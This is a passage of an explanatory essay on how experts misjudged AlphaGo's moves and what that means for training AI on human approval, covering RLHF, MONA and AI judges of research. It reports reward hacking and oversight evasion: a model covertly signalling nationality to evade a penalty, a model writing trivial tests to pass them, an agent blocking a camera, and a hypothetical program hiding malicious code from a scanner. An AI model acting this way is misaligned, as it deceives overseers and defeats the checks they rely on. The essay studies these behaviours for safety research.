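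A near-beginner lost the second game, in which two of his three much stronger advisers were dishonest. Short of time, he followed one dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook and lost his queen. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder. Afterwards he correctly identified both dishonest advisers, although during the game he had thought there was only one. Alex, by contrast, had judged the moves well but misjudged the advisers.

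Zane organised only these two games. One win in two is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any underlying chance of winning between about 1% and 99%. Zane ran no comparison games without advice or with only honest advisers, and the second player's trouble with chess notation makes his result harder to interpret.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports a larger experiment with AI advisers, in 14 settings of 20 games each. A group of four honest agents typically finished about two pawns ahead, but only half a pawn ahead when warned that one of them might be dishonest. When one of the four was dishonest and the others had not been warned, the group typically finished nearly three pawns behind.

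### When the engine explains itself

An engine that explains its own move acts as a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. In the 2024 language-model study, weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments with human advisers in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A chess engine can also obscure evidence, without any intention to deceive, by displaying a line of play that omits the opponent's best reply.

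An explanation of a move can be false of the position, or it can be true of the position but unrelated to why the engine chose the move. Aphyer's advice in the first Deception Chess game is an example of the second case, though from a human adviser. On move 21, Zane wanted to move Alex's queen to an active square. Aphyer thought this was the best move but made up a worry that Black might trap the queen there. Alex believed it and played a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that Black really could have trapped the queen, so the made-up reason was correct. An engine's evaluation can also be the real basis for its move and still be wrong, as AlphaGo's was in game 4.

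An analyst can test a proposed reason for a move by removing the feature it mentions and seeing what changes. In the thread on nine-by-nine openings, the best move in one position is an odd-looking black stone near the corner, and several readers could not see its purpose. A contributor compared the position with and without that stone and White's reply, and found that White eventually needs an extra defensive move only when both stones are on the board. Anyone can play through both versions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could test the importance of the pawn on h6 in the same way.

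An analyst can test whether a proposed reason explains the engine's move by changing the position so that the reason no longer applies, then running the engine again. If the engine still prefers the same move by a similar margin, the reason probably had little to do with its choice, even if it sounds sensible.

Measuring whether explanations help observers judge moves requires positions with known answers, such as those in endgame tablebases. In a hypothetical test, half of the moves could be errors, and observers would accept or reject each one.

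| | Sound moves accepted | Errors accepted | Share of accepted moves that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both kinds of explanation make observers accept more sound moves, so a test with only sound moves would not show the difference between the two kinds. The persuasive kind also makes observers accept more errors, and leaves them slightly worse at choosing which moves to trust than they were with no explanation.

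## What the cases imply for training AI on expert approval

A Go commentator's wrong verdict would affect how an engine plays only if developers trained the engine on such verdicts. Developers do train language models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare two answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If the people share a mistaken idea of what makes an answer good, the language model learns to give answers that fit it.

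DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning. If it had rewarded moves that experts approved of, training might have removed the shoulder hit that professionals doubted at first. Some researchers take this as a reason not to rely on approval. Others would give up such moves in exchange for safety.

### AlphaGo trained on human preference

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the comparison in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagines asking people which of two Go positions they prefer, collecting about 100,000 answers, and training AlphaGo to reach positions that a reward model based on those answers scores highly. Karpathy thinks this would not have led far, partly because people's preference for a position is only a proxy for winning. Worse, in his view, AlphaGo would soon have found bad positions that the reward model scored highly by accident because they were unlike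 anything in its data. He reports that language models fail in the same way and may start answering with "The the the the the the", so developers stop this kind of training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

Networks that learn from game results also have blind spots. AlphaGo overrated its position for about eight moves in game 4, and KataGo rated its chances above 99% in games it was about to lose. But when a program loses a self-play game, the result corrects its estimate. A reward model gets no such correction unless people supply new comparisons.

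Karpathy also describes the reward in a game like Go as "impossible to game". The first adversary that researchers trained against KataGo is a counterexample. It earned the reward for winning by exploiting a scoring technicality, without playing good Go.

If training on expert approval had removed only the shoulder hit, AlphaGo would have played about as well, since other moves were about equally good. How much such training weakens a system overall depends on how often people prefer the worse move and whether they make the same mistakes. If each of 101 independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two moves, the majority picks the better move about 98% of the time. If each instead has a 60% chance of preferring the worse move, because they have all learned the same misleading principle, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters would make it wrong more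 often.

Karpathy still considers RLHF useful because people can often choose the best of several answers, such as poems about paperclips, when they could not write a good one themselves. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of backflips, where choosing the better of two is easier than writing an exact formula for a good one. The lecture also describes a separate training stage for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

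### The ceiling on approval

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly against relying on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton devised the learning method that TD-Gammon used. They argue that prejudgement usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance, because the system cannot discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

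"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a teaching program or the strength of a new material. People can supply these rewards too. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Michael Redmond prejudged the shoulder hit when he first reacted to it, but he praised AlphaGo's game after it had won. A program trained on his later opinion would have learned partly from the result.

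Silver and Sutton also make the stronger claim that systems trained on human judgement "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This doesn't follow. Suppose an expert can correctly compare any two chess moves but often overlooks the best one when playing. A program that learned to make the same comparisons could apply them to every legal move and play better than the expert. If the expert instead ranked some good moves too low, the program would reject those moves too, so how well it can play depends on which good moves the expert can recognise.

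Their own proposal keeps a role for approval. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a network would turn measurements like heart rate and sleep into a reward. That network would then be adjusted based on how satisfied the user was. People would still judge whether the system was pursuing the right results, but they would no longer rate each action.

### Giving up strategies that people cannot judge

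Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *MONA*, treat the same limit as a protection against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A program can do this over several steps, for example by writing an easy test and then passing it. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that has the largest value of

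r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate, A, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer has to estimate how useful an action is without seeing what it leads to. In Go, the overseer's rating would determine the reward for a move, and winning the game later would not increase that reward. The program could still learn long plans, but only if each step looked useful to the overseer.

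Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer rates every action by exactly how well an expert would do taking over after it, the trained program does at least as well as the expert. If the ratings instead assume perfect play after the action, the program plays perfectly. This supports the point about the expert who compares moves better than they play, though no real overseer gives such exact ratings.

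### Hidden nationality in loan decisions

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewrite. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

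With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In a published example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score dropped sharply.

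The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to it. Ordinary training and MONA gave the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training also reinforced the summary that had led to a successful decision.

The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still passed it on covertly, so the penalty may not explain the concealment. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

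The researchers also tried basing the approval on results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the decision, and rewarded the summary according to the outcome. The hidden signals came back because the approval was now a reward for consequences, of the kind Silver and Sutton recommend.

The researchers had set up the rewards in this task to favour discrimination, so ordinary training produced accurate decisions by a forbidden method. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high even though its code did badly on the researchers' own tests. The version trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. Each experiment had only two steps, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect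 solutions at first so that training had something to improve. The experiments show that MONA can prevent this behaviour, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues say it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for a program trained with MONA to play AlphaGo's shoulder hit, because the foresight behind the move surprised people. MONA would keep the program from learning strategies that people fail to understand, whether harmful or excellent. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking, but they want it ready for much more capable systems. MONA does not address reward hacking in a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear.

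A designer can compromise by letting the program learn from the next few rewards. The researchers tried this in a simple simulated world, where a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Learning from more distant rewards tended to improve performance but also made the program more likely to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice.

Training on expert approval might weaken a Go program less than Farquhar and colleagues suggest, because they allow the overseer to commission a research team or hear the program's explanation before rating a move. Fan Hui, who soon came to admire the shoulder hit, might have approved it after a few minutes, though he already knew AlphaGo's play well. But an overseer who approves strange moves because the program is strong will also approve bad ones. Some commentators gave AlphaGo's losing reply in game 4 the same benefit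 of the doubt. More study does not always help. Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang analysed AlphaGo's corner attachment in the "Freedom" game and never decided whether it was good.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more hopeful, noting that models can now justify their actions in English. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that single-step reward hacking becomes more likely if a program can explain itself before the overseer rates it, since the program can then earn approval by being persuasive.

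Training on approval could also have corrected errors that rewards for winning missed, such as KataGo's blunders with ring-shaped groups, which an amateur could have recognised. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, but it still learned which moves worked from the results of games rather than from human ratings.

### From Go moves to other work

Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo as evidence that programs can already learn strategies that leading experts don't understand. People who extend this to AI in general tend to argue that human reviewers will miss bad outcomes, because experts misjudged superhuman moves and AI work outside games will be at least as hard to judge.

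Experts did misjudge some moves, but in the settled cases they were right about as often as they were wrong, and those cases became known because they were unusual. The safety concern is that reviewers will approve bad outcomes. The shoulder hit is an awkward example of this because the experts who doubted it were inclined to reject a good move. A reviewer who rejected everything unfamiliar would lose many good ideas but would be hard to fool. Better examples of mistaken approval are the observers who looked for hidden purposes in AlphaGo's mistakes and Google's suggestion that an apparent error in game 5 might be a creative new move.

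Researchers disagree about whether work outside games is as hard to judge as these moves. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate between AI systems, argues from experience in research and development that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He wrote this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, identifies this claim as his main disagreement with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*.

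Creating something can be easier than checking it, because the creator can stick to methods they understand. A programmer can write simple code, while a reviewer has to check whatever code they are given and may overlook a security hole. Similarly, Go players can avoid positions they find hard to evaluate, but someone judging AlphaGo's moves has to evaluate whatever positions AlphaGo plays into.

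Go experts saw a move without an explanation and could not run an experiment on it, whereas reviewers of scientific work can often ask for an explanation and an experiment. But Go experts could rely on fixed rules and centuries of published theory, which reviewers of truly new research lack. Some claims in Go are also very easy to check, such as how many liberties a group has. The games therefore don't support a single conclusion about expert approval in all other work.

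Several groups are trying to help reviewers judge better instead of limiting what programs learn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo. The goal is a verdict as good as the one the person would reach if they understood all the program's reasons and had unlimited time to think. The paper suggests debate as one method.

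### When the result is easier to judge than the move

Reviewers who can't judge the steps may still be able to judge the result. Nobody needed to understand AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge to see that AlphaGo had lost game 4. Silver and Sutton rely on this for safety. They argue that if a system began to maximise paperclip production at everyone's expense, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that this would not guarantee a system that does exactly what people want.

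Many tasks have no result as clear as a lost game. Karpathy asks how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. *TastyBench*, a project that tests how well AI models judge research, scores a paper by how quickly other researchers cite it, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. A program may also influence its own score, as the programming model did with its easy tests.

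Other results come too late. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures, but he also thinks companies can build valuable AI products without solving the problem of controlling them, so there may be nothing that forces anyone to solve it in time. Farquhar and colleagues say that correcting bad behaviour after the fact requires someone to notice it, find a fix that doesn't break the system, and be able to replace the system before it does serious damage. In their example, a program told to make money sends emails containing malicious code, and a scanner detects them. If the developers then train the program against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so the scanner no longer recognises it.

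Learning from results also takes many attempts. Distinguishing a move that wins 98% of the time from one that wins 95% takes about 585 games with each. A Go program can play these games automatically. If each attempt were a three-month research project, the same comparison would take 1,170 projects, or about 290 years for one team doing them one at a time. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials, such as drug trials, cannot be sped up this way, and think this may slow AI's self-improvement.

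The reply therefore works best where failures are easy to see, do little harm and happen often. Go meets all three conditions, which is partly why AlphaGo could learn moves that the human players it learned from would not have approved.

### Proofs and research proposals

Formal mathematics is close to Go in this respect. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more using an automatic proof checker. It learned to prove theorems in a way quite unlike human mathematicians. This did not affect its reward, because the checker accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones, however they look to an expert.

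The same kind of check now applies to major results. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So mathematicians could trust the result before they had an easy-to-follow proof. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and judge for themselves whether the theorem was worth proving.

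Research proposals have no such checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement between people in different discussion pairs, so the rise was not merely the result of partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix.

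The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

These figures measure agreement with the researchers, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If the researchers had confidently rejected a proposal that was better than it looked, like the shoulder hit, the test would have marked a model wrong for preferring it. Selecting pairs that people felt sure about removes careless disagreements, but not mistakes that experts share.

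Replacing human reviewers with AI models doesn't remove this problem, and it can add others. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, approved every proposal that experts considered sound, but it also approved almost 95% of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt cut the approval rate for unsound proposals to 44%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Training a program to get this model's approval under the standard prompt would have done little to steer it away from unsound ideas.

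*IdeaTaste* (2026) is the closest parallel to AlphaGo's commentators. It compared research proposals that AI models wrote from work available in 2025 with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers did worst. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign of weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. That may well be right, but experts who undervalued unfamiliar ideas would have produced the same ratings. To find out which explanation is correct, someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals, including some the experts rated lowest.
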